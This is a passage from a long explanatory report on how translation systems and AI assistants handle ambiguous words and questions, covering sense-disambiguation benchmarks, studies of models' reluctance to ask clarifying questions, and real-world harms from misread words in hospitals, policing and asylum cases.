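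GPT-4 is an old model, and current ones would very likely score higher. The absolute numbers are also less reliable because they leave out translations that appear on neither list, including a quarter of GPT-4's. When annotators reviewed the unlisted translations from some of the systems and added them to the lists, the average accuracy of all 22 systems rose from 28.5% to 48.1%. Comparisons between common and rare senses are more reliable than any single percentage.

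### Why ordinary translation scores miss these errors

Developers usually judge translation systems with automatic scores. BLEU, the best known, counts the short runs of words that a translation shares with a human one. COMET is a model trained to predict how people would rate a translation. Martelli and colleagues compared these and two other scores with their own results. In most languages, the scores ranked the systems in roughly the same order as their results did, because a system that handles ambiguous words well tends to translate everything else well too.

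Accuracy on ambiguous words rose from 40.6% with the smallest NLLB model to 57.8% with the largest, but all four automatic scores improved only modestly. The scores may be insensitive to errors on ambiguous words, or ordinary test texts may contain fewer of these words. The experiment can't separate the two explanations.

The first explanation is easy to see with BLEU. If one noun in a twenty-word sentence is wrong, the other nineteen words can still match the reference translation, but in an instruction that noun may determine what the agent does. The Spanish request in which event titles became job titles would probably have scored well, since nearly everything else in it was right. A company that chooses a translation layer by its BLEU score therefore learns little about whether it will translate such words correctly.

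### Does training on many languages help or hurt?

A model that learns many languages has to fit more words and meanings into the same space, so it might lose rare senses first. Martelli and colleagues tested this with OPUS, a family of small translation models. They compared models that translate from English into a single language with one of the same design and about the same size that translates into many. The multilingual model did worse in all seven languages. Its accuracy was 21.1% in German, against 34.9% for the German-only model, and 9.8% in Chinese, against 34.5% for the Chinese-only model.

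This comparison is fairly well controlled, but it covers only very small models, with roughly 74 million parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns in training). The smallest NLLB model, which covers about 200 languages, is about eight times as large. It scored 40.6%, better than the single-language OPUS models' average of 36.0%. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, because another multilingual model, with 1.2 billion parameters, scored 31.8%. The models also learned from different data, so these scores don't show how much each factor contributes.

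The dispute is also about whether languages should share vocabulary entries. Giving each language its own entry for a false friend helps keep the two meanings apart. But in the Dutch-English models of *Is Cross-Lingual Transfer in Bilingual Models Human-Like?*, separate entries also pushed apart words that mean the same in both languages. Sharing may help with those words, because what the model learns about a word in one language carries over to the other. *False Friends Are Not Foes* (2025) examines the overlap between vocabularies and defends it.

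Researchers also disagree about how knowledge of word senses transfers between languages. A model trained to tell senses apart in English can often do so in other languages without further training. *Multilinguality Does not Make Sense* (2025), which studies the factors behind this transfer, questions whether multilingual training explains it.

There is good evidence that adding languages makes a very small model lose some rare word senses, but much less reason to expect this of a large one. GPT-4, a general-purpose model that handles many languages, beat every dedicated translation system in the DiBiMT comparison.

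### When the field decides the sense

Words also change meaning between fields within one language, and translation makes these changes visible. Chinese has several words for the English word "system". In a legal text, "system" often means a framework of rules, which is "tixi" in Chinese, while the more literal translation is "xitong". In an example from *DMDTEval* (Man, Chen and colleagues, 2025), Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model, chose "xitong" for a legal sentence but switched to "tixi" when told that the sentence came from the field of law.

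Man and colleagues marked the ambiguous words in English texts from education, law, news, science and everyday speech, then counted how many Qwen translated correctly into Chinese. Qwen got 41.5% right when simply asked to translate, and 44.6% when the prompt also named the text's field.

Naming the field helped more when the field narrowed down a word's likely meaning. It added 7.1 points in science, where "power" in a physics text probably means energy and not authority. It added only 0.8 points in everyday speech, because everyday speech can be about almost anything. News is nearly as broad. In the news sentence "It's clear he doesn't have any power", "power" meant authority, but Qwen translated it as strength under one set of instructions.

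Asking the model to identify the field itself lowered its accuracy. Qwen got 45.6% of the ambiguous words right when it first read the sentence and then translated it, and 46.5% when it also knew the field. When it had to identify the field before translating, accuracy fell to 36.7%. In science, it fell by 15 points. A wrong guess about the field can make the model mistranslate a word it would otherwise have got right, because it chooses a sense that fits the guess.

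More detailed hints did not help either. Labelling the field of each word, instead of the whole sentence, lowered accuracy to 39.1%. Adding field labels to a set of sample translations lowered accuracy from 42.1% to 38.5%.

A larger model would probably identify fields more reliably, so guessing the field may hurt only small models. The safer conclusion is that a short, correct field label helps. An assistant inside a law firm's document system could get the label from that software without asking anyone, and a programming tool could do the same for a word like "key", which means one thing in a database and another in encryption. But the label describes the setting, so it can mislead when a request is about something else, as when a lawyer asks for help with the office heating system and doesn't mean "system" in the sense of a framework of rules.

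### How finely should a test divide senses?

Low scores can also come from the way a test divides meanings. In *WiC is Not WSD*, Zhou, Rezaee and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of testing the same skill in English. In standard word-sense disambiguation (WSD), the model chooses from a fixed list of senses. In Word-in-Context (WiC), the task is to determine whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. WiC normally comes without a list, so the model has to determine how different two uses must be to count as different senses.

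Zhou and colleagues tested six open models from the Llama, DeepSeek and Mistral families, all older than the best current ones. They ran WiC with broad senses, such as the financial and river meanings of "bank", and with the much finer distinctions of WordNet, a large English dictionary database. They also tried adding a list of senses to WiC. The table gives the models' average accuracy when they reasoned before answering.

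| Task | With a list of senses | Without a list |
|---|---|---|
| Pick the sense in one sentence (broad senses) | 92.7 | – |
| Compare two sentences (broad senses) | 84.9 | 78.5 |
| Compare two sentences (fine senses) | 71.4 | 66.8 |

The same models could therefore look very good or fairly poor at understanding words, depending on the test. Their 66.8% on the comparisons is weak, since guessing would give 50%. Adding a list of senses helped at both levels. The list defines the senses as well as showing how finely to divide them, so the improvement doesn't come purely from knowing where one sense ends and another begins.

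Low scores on fine senses are due in large part to disagreement about where one sense ends and the next begins, while errors on broad senses more often show real misunderstanding. Annotators reviewed 140 cases in which a model's answer on fine senses differed from the official one. They judged the model's answer correct in 76 cases and found that the model had misunderstood the word in one or both sentences in only 19. In 120 such cases on broad senses, they judged the model's answer correct in 39 and found that it had misunderstood the word in 54.

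When models misjudged where one sense ended and another began, they usually split a single sense in two. One model said "club" had different senses in two sentences because one was about a social or sports club and the other about a club as a decision-making body. The official answer was that both meant an organised group. On the broad-sense test, where half the pairs had the same meaning, the models answered "different" between 61% and 69% of the time, depending on the set-up. Reasoning before answering raised accuracy on broad senses but slightly lowered it on fine ones, perhaps because having to explain an answer makes a model more likely to find differences.

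Breaking the task into steps helped the weaker models. Zhou and colleagues had each model choose the word's sense in each of the two sentences separately, then checked whether the choices matched. The small Mistral model's accuracy rose from 61.5% to 82.3%, while the large Llama model, already at about 95%, lost nearly two points. The small model could evidently identify the senses but had trouble comparing them.

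No dictionary has the right number of senses for someone giving instructions. A distinction between two meanings matters only if they call for different actions. If a user says "Email the club about Saturday", the message goes to the same address whether the club is a group of friends or a committee, so the model doesn't need to know which is meant. For "Book a coach", the distinction matters because a bus and a trainer come from different suppliers. A model that divides senses as finely as WordNet could find an ambiguity in almost any request, and it would be tiresome to use if it asked about each one.

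### When the context leaves the sense open

The tests described here almost exclusively measure whether a model can choose the right sense when the context makes it clear. Noticing that the context leaves the sense unclear is a different skill. Martelli and colleagues told their annotators to discard any sentence whose context left the word's meaning in doubt. StingrayBench and WiC have no answer option such as "impossible to tell". Man and colleagues take the field of the text as given and count only one meaning as correct.

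These choices are reasonable for a test, because test questions need known answers, but they exclude the requests on which an assistant most needs to stop and think. Neither a careful reader nor a model should doubt what "shot" means in "He poured a shot of whiskey", but a careful reader who knows nothing else about the user should be unsure whether "Book a coach for Saturday" refers to a bus or a trainer.

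A test like DiBiMT can catch the error when a model falls back on a word's most common sense even though the context points to a rare one. But when the context leaves the sense open, the most common sense gives a plausible answer, and none of these tests would show that anything was wrong. A model could choose the right sense in 95% of test sentences and still book a bus for someone who asked for a "coach" and meant a trainer, without detecting the ambiguity.

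## Do models notice ambiguity, and do they say so?

The word-sense tests didn't let models answer that the context left a meaning open. Other researchers have tested whether models notice that a whole question has several readings, and whether they mention it. Models told to look for ambiguity often find it, but they also flag many unambiguous questions. If they are given only the question, they nearly always answer it without asking for clarification.

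### Two collections of ambiguous questions

Most of this research relies on two datasets. *AmbigQA* (Min, Michael and colleagues, 2020) built the first from 14,042 questions that people had typed into Google. Annotators searched Wikipedia for every plausible answer, and when they found more than one, they rewrote the question once for each answer. One user asked when the first Harry Potter film came out. The question looks clear, but the film premiered in London on 4 November 2001 and reached cinemas on 16 November. About half of the questions had several answers, and in many cases this was clear only after reading Wikipedia.

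In a sample of 100 questions, the most common cause of ambiguity was an event that the question did not fully specify, such as the wedding of a television couple who married twice. Other questions left unclear which person, date or property the user meant. Min and colleagues have no category for words with several senses, although "come out" in the Harry Potter question comes close to being an example.

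The second dataset, *AMBROSIA* (Saparina and Lapata, 2024), covers requests to databases. It contains 846 small databases and 1,277 questions that stay ambiguous even for someone who can see all the data. "What activities does each gym offer?" could mean a separate list for each gym or only the activities that every gym offers. In a request for screenwriters and editors on a certain type of contract, the contract could apply to both groups or only to the editors. Saparina and Lapata left out words with several senses, such as "Mississippi" for the river and the state, because they considered them less common in this setting.

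When told that a question might be ambiguous and asked for a database query for each reading, Llama 3 70B, the best of the 2024 models at this task, produced all the correct queries for only 1.9% of the ambiguous questions. It also strongly favored some readings over others. In the contract questions for which it got at least one reading right, it applied the contract to both groups about 98% of the time.

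*CLAMBER* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, 2024) tested the models of that time on about 12,000 items, with similar results. The models were poor at identifying ambiguous requests and at writing useful questions about them. Worked examples and step-by-step reasoning helped only a little, and could make the models overconfident.

### Models that recognise ambiguity rarely ask about it

A model might fail to ask a clarifying question because it does not notice the ambiguity, or because it notices and answers anyway. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, tried to separate these explanations. They gave ten models from the GPT, Claude and Qwen families 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, 575 labelled ambiguous and 425 labelled clear. In one test, the model judged whether each question was ambiguous. In the other, it responded to each question, and a second model checked whether the response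 contained an answer, a refusal or a clarifying question.

The table shows the results for six of the models, as percentages of each kind of question.

| Model | Ambiguous questions it called ambiguous | Clear questions it called ambiguous | Ambiguous questions it asked about | Clear questions it asked about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.3 | 61.9 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5 | 51.8 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
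| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7 | 68.2 | 1.9 | 2.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7 | 61.6 | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8 | 30.4 | 2.3 | 0.2 |
| GPT-4 | 15.0 | 5.9 | 0.5 | 0.0 |

Eight of the ten models recognised between 60% and 80% of the ambiguous questions. None asked about more than 4.9% of them, and seven asked about fewer than 1%.

The recognition rates are less impressive than they look, because many of the models called most questions ambiguous. Qwen2.5-14B called 70% of the ambiguous questions ambiguous, but also 68% of the clear ones, so it could hardly tell them apart. The average difference across the ten models was only about 12 percentage points. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with differences of about 24 points, and "knowing but not showing" describes them better than the others. Claude 3.5 Haiku asked for clarification most often, but did so slightly more often for clear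 questions than for ambiguous ones.

Su and Cardie then repeated both tests with Wikipedia passages attached to each question. The passages made answers more accurate, but the models asked for clarification even less often. Claude 3.5 Haiku asked for it on 2.4% of the ambiguous questions, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 0.3%. Su and Cardie suggest that models treat relevant text as a sign that the question has an answer.

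The judging test complicates this explanation. With the passages, GPT-4o called fewer questions ambiguous, but its false alarms fell more than its correct detections. On average, the ten models called ambiguous questions ambiguous more often than clear ones, by about 12 points without the passages and about 21 with them. The passages helped the models tell the two kinds of question apart but made them less likely to ask for clarification. An assistant that searches the web before it answers could have the same problem.

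### How far to trust these numbers

The models were already old when the study appeared in May 2026. The age of the Claude results is uncertain, because the main text names Claude 3.5 models while an appendix table for an extra run lists Claude 4.5 models. Su and Cardie also told the models to answer each question directly, which discourages asking for clarification. The models would probably have asked more often if the test had allowed them to either answer or ask.

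The scoring has no category for hedging. If a model gave both Harry Potter dates and explained the difference, the second model would record an answer and no question. The study therefore shows that models rarely asked for clarification, but it doesn't show that they rarely pointed out the ambiguity.

The second model's labels are also inconsistent. It labelled 99.5% of GPT-4.1's responses to ambiguous questions as containing an answer, 0.3% as containing a clarifying question, and none as containing a refusal. It should therefore have labelled about 99% as an answer and nothing else, but it labelled only 91.7% that way. Errors of this size could easily change the ranking of the models, but are unlikely to hide it if a model regularly asks for clarification.

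Some of the questions may also be mislabeled. In *Diversity is Not Ambiguity*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) argue that a question is ambiguous only if its valid answers can't all be true under one reading. By this standard, "What is the capital of Georgia?" is ambiguous because Tbilisi is the capital of the country and Atlanta of the U.S. state, while "Where is the Colosseum?" is clear because the Colosseum is in Rome, Italy and Europe all at once. The same standard classifies as clear 206 AmbigQA questions that earlier work had flagged as ambiguous.

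Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026) checked AmbigQA by hand in *What Is a Clarification?* and found other mistakes. For example, the dataset treats a question about the latest version of the iPhone's software as ambiguous and gives answers for three different years, although "latest" allows only one answer at a time. A model that correctly called this question clear would have been marked wrong.

### Do training rewards discourage questions?

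Su and Cardie attribute the lack of questions to how companies train models. In preference training, people or another model compare two responses, and training makes responses like the preferred one more likely. A direct answer usually looks more helpful than a question, so a model may learn to answer even when it could recognise the ambiguity. Su and Cardie did not test this explanation.

An older study did test part of it. In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) trained Mistral 7B, a small open model, first on example conversations and then on preferences, saving ten versions during each stage. They had each version write the supporter's replies in emotional support chats between two people, and compared these with the human supporter's replies at the same points.

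Training on example conversations had no clear effect on whether the model clarified at the same points as the human. Preference training made the match worse the longer it went on (correlation −0.78). This is consistent with the preference data, in which 13.8% of the preferred responses contained a question, compared with 18.4% of the rejected ones.

This only partly supports the explanation. Clarifying questions appeared in 0.5% of replies before preference training and 0.9% after it, a difference too small to tell whether the rate changed. Human supporters asked them in 3.1% of their replies. Preference training seems to have harmed the model's timing, but its questions were already rare. The example conversations may explain why they were rare, because the assistant asked a question of any kind in only about 12% of them. A model could therefore learn to answer straight away by imitating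 these conversations, before anyone rewards it for doing so.

A better test would train two copies of a current model on the same preference data, except that the second copy's data would favour a clarifying question whenever the request was ambiguous. Researchers could then run both of Su and Cardie's tests on each copy. If rewards are the main cause, the second copy should ask for clarification on more of the ambiguous questions while judging ambiguity about as well as the first. If its judgment also improved, the training would have taught it to notice ambiguity as well as to mention it. The test would need to keep the clear questions, because otherwise a model that had learned to ask about everything would also appear to improve.

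*ClarEval* (Li, Wu and Chang, 2026) removed information from programming tasks or replaced a precise term with a vague one, then gave the tasks to eleven coding systems with an instruction that encouraged asking questions. In their first reply, GPT-5-Coder, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked about roughly 85% of the main points that experts had said needed clarifying. These models are newer than most of Su and Cardie's, so the two results aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that an instruction can prompt questions a model would not otherwise ask.

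Every task in ClarEval was unclear or incomplete, so the test can't show whether the models would also ask unnecessary questions about a clear task. Vague terms such as "clean up" caused more trouble than missing information, perhaps because a familiar word with an unclear meaning leaves no obvious gap in the instruction.

### How many of the answers does the model know?

Even a model willing to ask can ask only about readings it has thought of. Tang and colleagues illustrate this with the question "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 one. A model that knows only the 2016 film would not recognize that there are two answers to choose between.

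They call the number of valid answers to a question its world ambiguity, which is two here regardless of the model. Model ambiguity is the number of those answers that a particular model can give, so here it can be two, one or zero. In their tests, larger models could give more of the valid answers, though even the strongest could give far fewer than AmbigQA lists.

Their method for estimating model ambiguity, CircleClar, has the model write a clarified question for each answer and then answer that question. It first asks the model six times to list every plausible answer to the original question and merges the lists. For each answer, the model then writes a clarified question that should have only that answer, without giving the answer away. For Sterling Holloway, the question might be "Who voiced the snake in the 1967 animated film The Jungle Book?"

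The model then answers each clarified question ten times. CircleClar keeps the original answer if it is the most common reply and appears at least six times. If the model had also listed an actor who never played the snake, it would have trouble writing a sensible version of the question with that name as the answer, so CircleClar would probably discard the name.

The model should say it doesn't know if no answers are left, answer if one is left, and ask for clarification if two or more are left. CircleClar counts answers rather than wordings, so it ignores differences that don't change the answer. If the same actor had voiced the snake in both films, there would be only one answer and the model wouldn't need to ask.

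### How well CircleClar works

To check the method, Tang and colleagues established which answers each model had by giving it the clarified questions written by people and recording which ones it reliably answered correctly. They used 1,000 AmbigQA questions, 96 AMBROSIA requests, and 100 questions whose labels they had corrected by hand. The F1 score combines the share of recovered answers that were right with the share of known answers that the method found.

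CircleClar had the best F1 in seven of twelve combinations of model and dataset. On the corrected questions, it scored 74.1 with GPT-5.4-mini, compared with 59.4 for asking the model once to list all the answers. With GPT-5.5, a stronger model, the two methods scored almost the same, at 68.9 and 68.5. The repeated answering mainly removes invented answers, and a stronger model produces fewer of them.

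An older method called ICE did better with GPT-5.5, scoring 77.9. It writes several clarified questions and then answers them, whereas CircleClar starts from answers. Tang and colleagues adapted ICE for this task and tuned its cut-off separately for each model and dataset, which gave it an advantage.

They also tested whether a model could use the number of recovered answers to decide when to answer, ask for clarification or admit that it did not know. CircleClar produced the best choices overall. Explaining the rule alone brought little consistent improvement, so a model that can follow the rule still needs help working out how many answers it has.

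CircleClar can't detect a mistake that a model makes consistently. If a model has wrongly learned that a third actor voiced the snake in the 1967 film, it will give that name in reply to the clarified question too. The method also misses readings that the model can identify but can't answer. For example, a model may identify both films but be able to give the cast of only one. CircleClar would count one answer and let the model give it, when it would be more helpful to say which film the answer is for.

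Lee and colleagues object to defining ambiguity by one model's knowledge, because whether a question counts as ambiguous then depends on the model chosen and can change with every update. This is a good reason not to use model ambiguity as the standard for how a system should behave. The person asking about the 1967 film gets the wrong answer whether or not the model has information about the film. But model ambiguity helps explain why the system didn't ask for clarification, and the right fix depends on the reason.

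### When the second sense never comes up

The same reasoning applies to words, although none of these studies tests it on false friends. The Malay word "pelatih" can mean "trainer" or "trainee". An agent that knows only "trainer" would see one reading of a request about every "pelatih" and have no reason to ask which was meant. Rewarding it for asking, or instructing it to ask whenever a request is unclear, would not help. CircleClar would not catch the error either, because the agent would return to "trainer" every time.

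A model can also overlook a sense it has learned. On the corrected questions, GPT-5.5's single list contained, on average, only 69% of the answers it could reliably give once the question was spelled out. ICE recovered 85%, which suggests that a model finds more readings if it first considers what the user might have meant. The hotel request is probably an example of such an oversight. A large model can translate "eventuell" as "possibly", but an English sentence containing "eventually" does little to cue the German word.

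A developer could ask a model what a word means in each language to find out whether it lacks one of the senses or fails to apply it. GPT-4o recognised Arabic and Hebrew false friends better in isolation than in sentences, so it evidently had some knowledge that it didn't use in context. For a model like that, a note about the user's first language might be enough. A model that lacks the sense needs a dictionary, a glossary or a human translator.

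Missing senses may also contribute to agents' lower scores on ambiguous tasks outside English, but those results don't separate this cause from others. The datasets in this section don't help, because they are in English and contain few questions that depend on a word's sense. One of Su and Cardie's categories includes polysemy and translation, with the example "What is the flower of the dead in Spanish?", but they don't report separately how often models recognised this kind of ambiguity.

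### What people do with ambiguous instructions

People don't always ask either. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (Madge, Purver and Poesio, 2025) examines 100 typed conversations from a building game in which an architect, who can see a target structure, tells a builder where to put coloured blocks. Earlier researchers had marked the clarifying questions and the ambiguous references, such as a "that" which could refer to more than one thing.

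The conversations contained 182 clarifying questions, but Madge and colleagues found only one that came near an ambiguous reference. Many of the ambiguous references were harmless. When an architect said "that's perfect", the builder didn't need to know exactly what "that" covered. Builders did ask about details that would change the structure. For example, one builder who was told to place two orange blocks to the right of another asked how they should be oriented.

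Guessing sometimes led to extra work. When one architect referred to "the previous one", the builder chose the wrong block and had to redo the work. At the same point in the conversation, a language model asked which of two places the architect meant. Llama 3.3 70B asked a relevant question about five of the 16 ambiguous references to blocks, while the human builders asked about none. These numbers are small, and the models, unlike the human builders, were told they must ask if anything was unclear, so the comparison doesn't show that models are naturally more careful.

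The conversations Shaikh and colleagues studied had no such instruction and showed the opposite pattern. Human language teachers asked for clarification in 3.8% of their messages, while GPT-3.5 did so in 0.6% of its replies at the same points.

Builders in the game could also guess at little risk, since the architect was watching and could correct them straight away. They often placed the blocks first and then asked "like that?" The models never did this. Asking afterwards works well when a mistake is visible and easy to undo, as with a misplaced block, but not when an agent has already deleted something.

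## What have confident misreadings cost?

Doctors, police officers and judges have acted on misread words, sometimes with results far harder to undo than a misplaced block.

### "Intoxicado" in a Florida hospital

In 1980, 18-year-old Willie Ramirez arrived at a South Florida hospital in a coma. He had developed a severe headache after eating lunch at a Wendy's. His mother and his girlfriend's mother blamed a bad hamburger and thought he was "intoxicado". In NPR's *In The Hospital, A Bad Translation Can Destroy A Life*, the medical interpreter Helen Eby explains that the Spanish word covers illness from anything a person has swallowed, whether food or a drug. The doctors took it to mean "intoxicated" and sent Ramirez to intensive care with a diagnosis of "probable intentional drug overdose".

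In fact he had bleeding in his brain. According to Working Immigrants' *An intoxicating error* (2016), two days passed before a doctor noticed neurological signs, and by then the damage was permanent. The $71 million settlement was meant to cover round-the-clock care for the rest of his life.

The mother told Gail Price-Wise, who researched the case, that she had spoken to the doctor in English, though people usually tell the story as one about a mistranslated Spanish word. She remembered saying that the hamburger had "intoxicated" him, and that there had been no alcohol and no drugs. If her memory was right, "intoxicated" was a false friend in a second-language speaker's English, like "eventually" in the hotel request. Her denial of alcohol and drugs also contradicted the overdose reading, which gave the doctor a good reason to ask what she meant.

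A Spanish-speaking doctor might not have helped. One of the physicians present came from Bolivia, and Working Immigrants reports that people there do not know the Cuban meaning of the word. Eby describes this broad meaning as ordinary Spanish, so the accounts differ on how regional it is.

The misreading of "intoxicado" was not the only cause. According to Price-Wise's account, as quoted on the blog of Canopy, a medical-language company, the first physical examination also pointed to an overdose. The family was also wrong in thinking that Ramirez had food poisoning. Understanding the word correctly would not have given the doctors the diagnosis, but it would have removed one of their reasons to stop looking for it. During the lawsuit, the family's side claimed that he could have walked out of the hospital if a neurosurgeon had seen him earlier, but the settlement left that claim untested.

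### "Good morning" on Facebook

In October 2017, a Palestinian construction worker at a West Bank settlement posted a Facebook photo of himself beside a bulldozer, with the caption "good morning" in Arabic. Facebook's automatic translation turned the caption into "attack them" in Hebrew and "hurt them" in English. Israeli police arrested him on suspicion of incitement, then released him when they discovered the mistake.

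Most of the details come from the Israeli newspaper Haaretz, including the claim that no Arabic-speaking officer read the post before the arrest. Police confirmed only the suspicion, the mistaken arrest and the release, according to the Express Tribune's *'Good morning' Facebook post leads to arrest of Palestinian* (2017), a report from the news agency AFP. Facebook admitted the translation error in a statement that appears in The Forward's *Palestinian Arrested After Facebook Translates ‘Good Morning’ As ‘Attack Them’*.

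It is less clear why the software failed. Gizmodo's *Palestinian Man Arrested After Facebook Auto-Translates ‘Good Morning’ as ‘Attack Them’* recounts that Arabic speakers told Haaretz that Facebook's spelling of the phrase in Latin letters was not a real Arabic word but resembled the verb "to hurt". Language Log's *"Good morning" considered dangerous* calls that description puzzling. But "attack them" is not a sense of "good morning", so this was a translation failure, not a case of polysemy.

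Any officer who read Arabic could have caught the error in seconds. The photo might have reassured the officers, but attackers had used bulldozers before, and The Forward reports that the one in the picture especially worried police. As with Ramirez's physical examination, a second piece of evidence happened to fit the wrong reading.

### The dispute over "mokusatsu"

A popular story, which an article from the University of Texas Permian Basin treats as a myth, blames the atomic bombings of Japan on a mistranslation. In July 1945, the Allies' Potsdam Declaration demanded Japan's unconditional surrender, and Prime Minister Suzuki used the word "mokusatsu" in his response. According to the story, he meant that his government was withholding comment, but translators wrote that it was ignoring the demand, and the United States dropped the bombs as a result. The entry on Kris Yotam's wiki dates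 the mistranslation argument to 1950.

Critics of the story argue that Suzuki's statement as a whole was an unambiguous refusal, whichever English word one picks. The historian Tsuyoshi Hasegawa objects on different grounds. According to Richard Frank's summary in a roundtable from ISSF, a forum for security scholars, Hasegawa argues that President Truman and Secretary of State Byrnes deliberately left out any promise that Japan could keep its monarchy. They wanted Japan to reject the terms, in his view, because a rejection would justify using the bomb. He also considers it a myth that Japan rejected the terms at all.

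These objections contradict each other about what Japan said, but both make it doubtful that a better translation would have changed the American decision. The bombings therefore do not belong in a list of harms caused by misreadings.

### Asylum claims

In asylum cases, a wrong word can make an honest person look like a liar, because officials compare what applicants say on different occasions. *Cultural, linguistic and procedural barriers to access to justice* (Durdiyeva, 2026), a study for the Public Law Project, gives a British example. According to EIN, an immigration-law information service, an applicant's witness statement said that a young woman's mother had "beaten" her, and a judge held the wording against him. A higher tribunal pointed out that "beat" need not mean a serious assault, and found that a nuance lost in interpretation should not damage his credibility.

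Machine translation has caused similar problems in the United States. Respond Crisis Translation's *The Guardian on Respond’s language rights interventions* describes a domestic violence survivor who had been abused by "mi jefe", which literally means "my boss" but is also a common colloquial way to say "my father". An AI system translated it as "my boss", and officials at first denied her asylum. In another case, a machine changed every "I" in an Afghan woman's statement to "we", and her application failed. The group reports that its human translators helped win both cases.

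This account comes from an advocacy group that supplies the human translators it recommends. Rest of World's *AI translation is jeopardizing Afghan asylum claims* (2023) independently describes a Pashto-speaking refugee whose asylum claim a US court turned down because her written application did not match her interviews. This appears to be the same Afghan case, which the Lowy Institute has since retold, so several articles may describe one incident. None of these accounts gives an error rate. Exposure to such errors is probably growing, though. Verfassungsblog's *Navigating Technologies in Asylum Procedures in Austria* (2025) describes asylum authorities across the EU adopting AI tools, including automated translation, to save time and money.

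### Error rates in medicine

The data from medicine are better. *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions* (Martos, Fields and colleagues, 2025) compared professional translations of 34 real discharge instructions from Seattle Children's Hospital with translations by Azure AI Translator, a dedicated translation system. Discharge instructions tell patients leaving the hospital what medicine to take and when to seek help. Other professional translators graded 148 sections without knowing which version they were reading. An error counted as clinically impactful if it could harm the patient, impair care or delay it. The table gives the percentage of texts with such an error.

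| Language | Sections, machine | Sections, human | Whole instructions, machine | Whole instructions, human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 7 | 7 | 24 | 12 |
| Vietnamese | 41 | 14 | 82 | 38 |
| Chinese | 52 | 20 | 88 | 59 |
| Somali | 92 | 13 | 97 | 32 |

The graders were strict enough to find a clinically impactful error in more than half of the professional human Chinese translations, so the machine's 88% cannot mean that nearly nine in ten families would have come to harm. The difference between machine and human is more informative, and it is very large in Somali.

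Kong, Fernandez and colleagues reported much milder results in *Evaluation of the accuracy and safety of machine translation* (2025). ChatGPT-4 and Google Translate got at least 90% of sentences right in Spanish and Chinese, and the potential for clinical harm was 6% or less. The Seattle study tested different systems, but its stricter graders probably explain part of the gap too.

Translation accuracy depends heavily on the system used. In *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT, Google Translate, and UD Talk for Chinese-to-Japanese Translation* (Chao, Huang and colleagues, 2026), medical interpreters rated translations of 40 exchanges from real consultations. GPT-4o received a median accuracy score of 5 out of 5, and Google Translate received 2. Chao and colleagues left out exchanges that all the systems translated identically, so the difference is larger than it would be over a whole conversation.

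Speech is harder to translate than writing. In *Google Translate Voice App vs. Qualified Interpreters*, Feinberg, Lee-Laminack and colleagues (2026) tested 14 passages of real doctors' speech, including each "um" and "ah", translated into six languages. In early 2026, 33.3% of the app's translations were clinically wrong, compared with 4.8% of those by trained interpreters. The app's error rate was 14.3% in Spanish and Vietnamese and 42.9% in Amharic, Arabic, Burmese and Swahili. One instruction began "Every morning even if you don't have a headache" and came back as "If you don't have a headache every morning". The sample is small, and the graders worked from English back-translations, which may have added errors.

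Some translation mistakes don't matter. Kim, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Open-Source Large Language Models in Psychiatry*, had a small open model translate 200 Korean psychiatric notes into English. It made about two errors per 250 words, but reviewers judged that none would change the diagnosis. The same model then named the right diagnosis for 74.5% of patients when it worked from its own English translations, compared with 59% when it worked from the Korean originals.

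### Wrong senses, missing words and invented text

Some of these medical errors clearly come from choosing the wrong sense of a word. *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (Wu, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google Translate turned "dates" into the Albanian for "appointments" in instructions about bleeding in pregnancy. In Seattle, an instruction to check a child's feeding tube before each meal became one to check the "test tube", an error the graders put in their most harmful category. In *Fluent but not fail-safe* (Seibold, Leichenich and colleagues, 2026), radiologists checked 310 German reports that DeepL had translated into English. DeepL had translated "Mehrsklerosierung", which means increased hardening, usually of bone, as "multiple sclerosis", a disease of the nervous system.

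The share of errors caused by choosing the wrong sense of a word is unknown, because these studies grade errors by seriousness or sort them by medical content. Other kinds of error are common. The worst errors in Seattle included a missing instruction to take rescue medication, and Wu and colleagues' translators worried most about acronyms that patients would not recognise. In *Using artificial intelligence based language interpretation in non-urgent paediatric emergency consultations*, omissions and additions were rare. Wrong words were more common, but many of them came from mishearing, as when "little one" became "Italy won".

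The mix of errors also varies by language. *Is MT Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* (2026) found that models often invented text for Dinka and Kanuri, two African languages with very little training text, and in medical conversations sometimes invented all of it. Always picking the right sense of a word would have prevented the feeding-tube error, but it would not help a Dinka speaker who received an invented instruction.

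### What makes a misreading expensive

The harm from a misreading depends first on whether anyone can undo the resulting action. Police could release the man they had arrested, and a tribunal can reverse an asylum refusal if the applicant has the help and time to appeal, but Ramirez's brain damage was permanent. If an agent deletes contacts from a phone, the owner may not have a backup.

A fluent mistake is also more dangerous than an obvious one. One Seattle translation told parents to expect "changes in poetry" after surgery, where the English had "sensation". A puzzled parent might phone the hospital. A mistranslation that reads "multiple sclerosis" looks normal in a radiology report because it is a real diagnosis. In Seibold and colleagues' study, 65.2% of the radiologists' ratings were good or excellent, but a high average score is compatible with a few alarming errors. Automated scores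 did not reliably identify the reports that at least one radiologist had rated poor.

Often nobody in the conversation can read both versions. A Somali-speaking parent cannot compare the translated instructions with the English, and the doctor cannot read the Somali. In the paediatric emergency study, clinician and patient watched a live transcript of their speech, which exposed every error that began with a misheard word or misunderstood syntax. But each speaker was checking words in their own language, so if the software transcribes "tube" correctly and then translates it as "test tube", the English transcript does not show the error.

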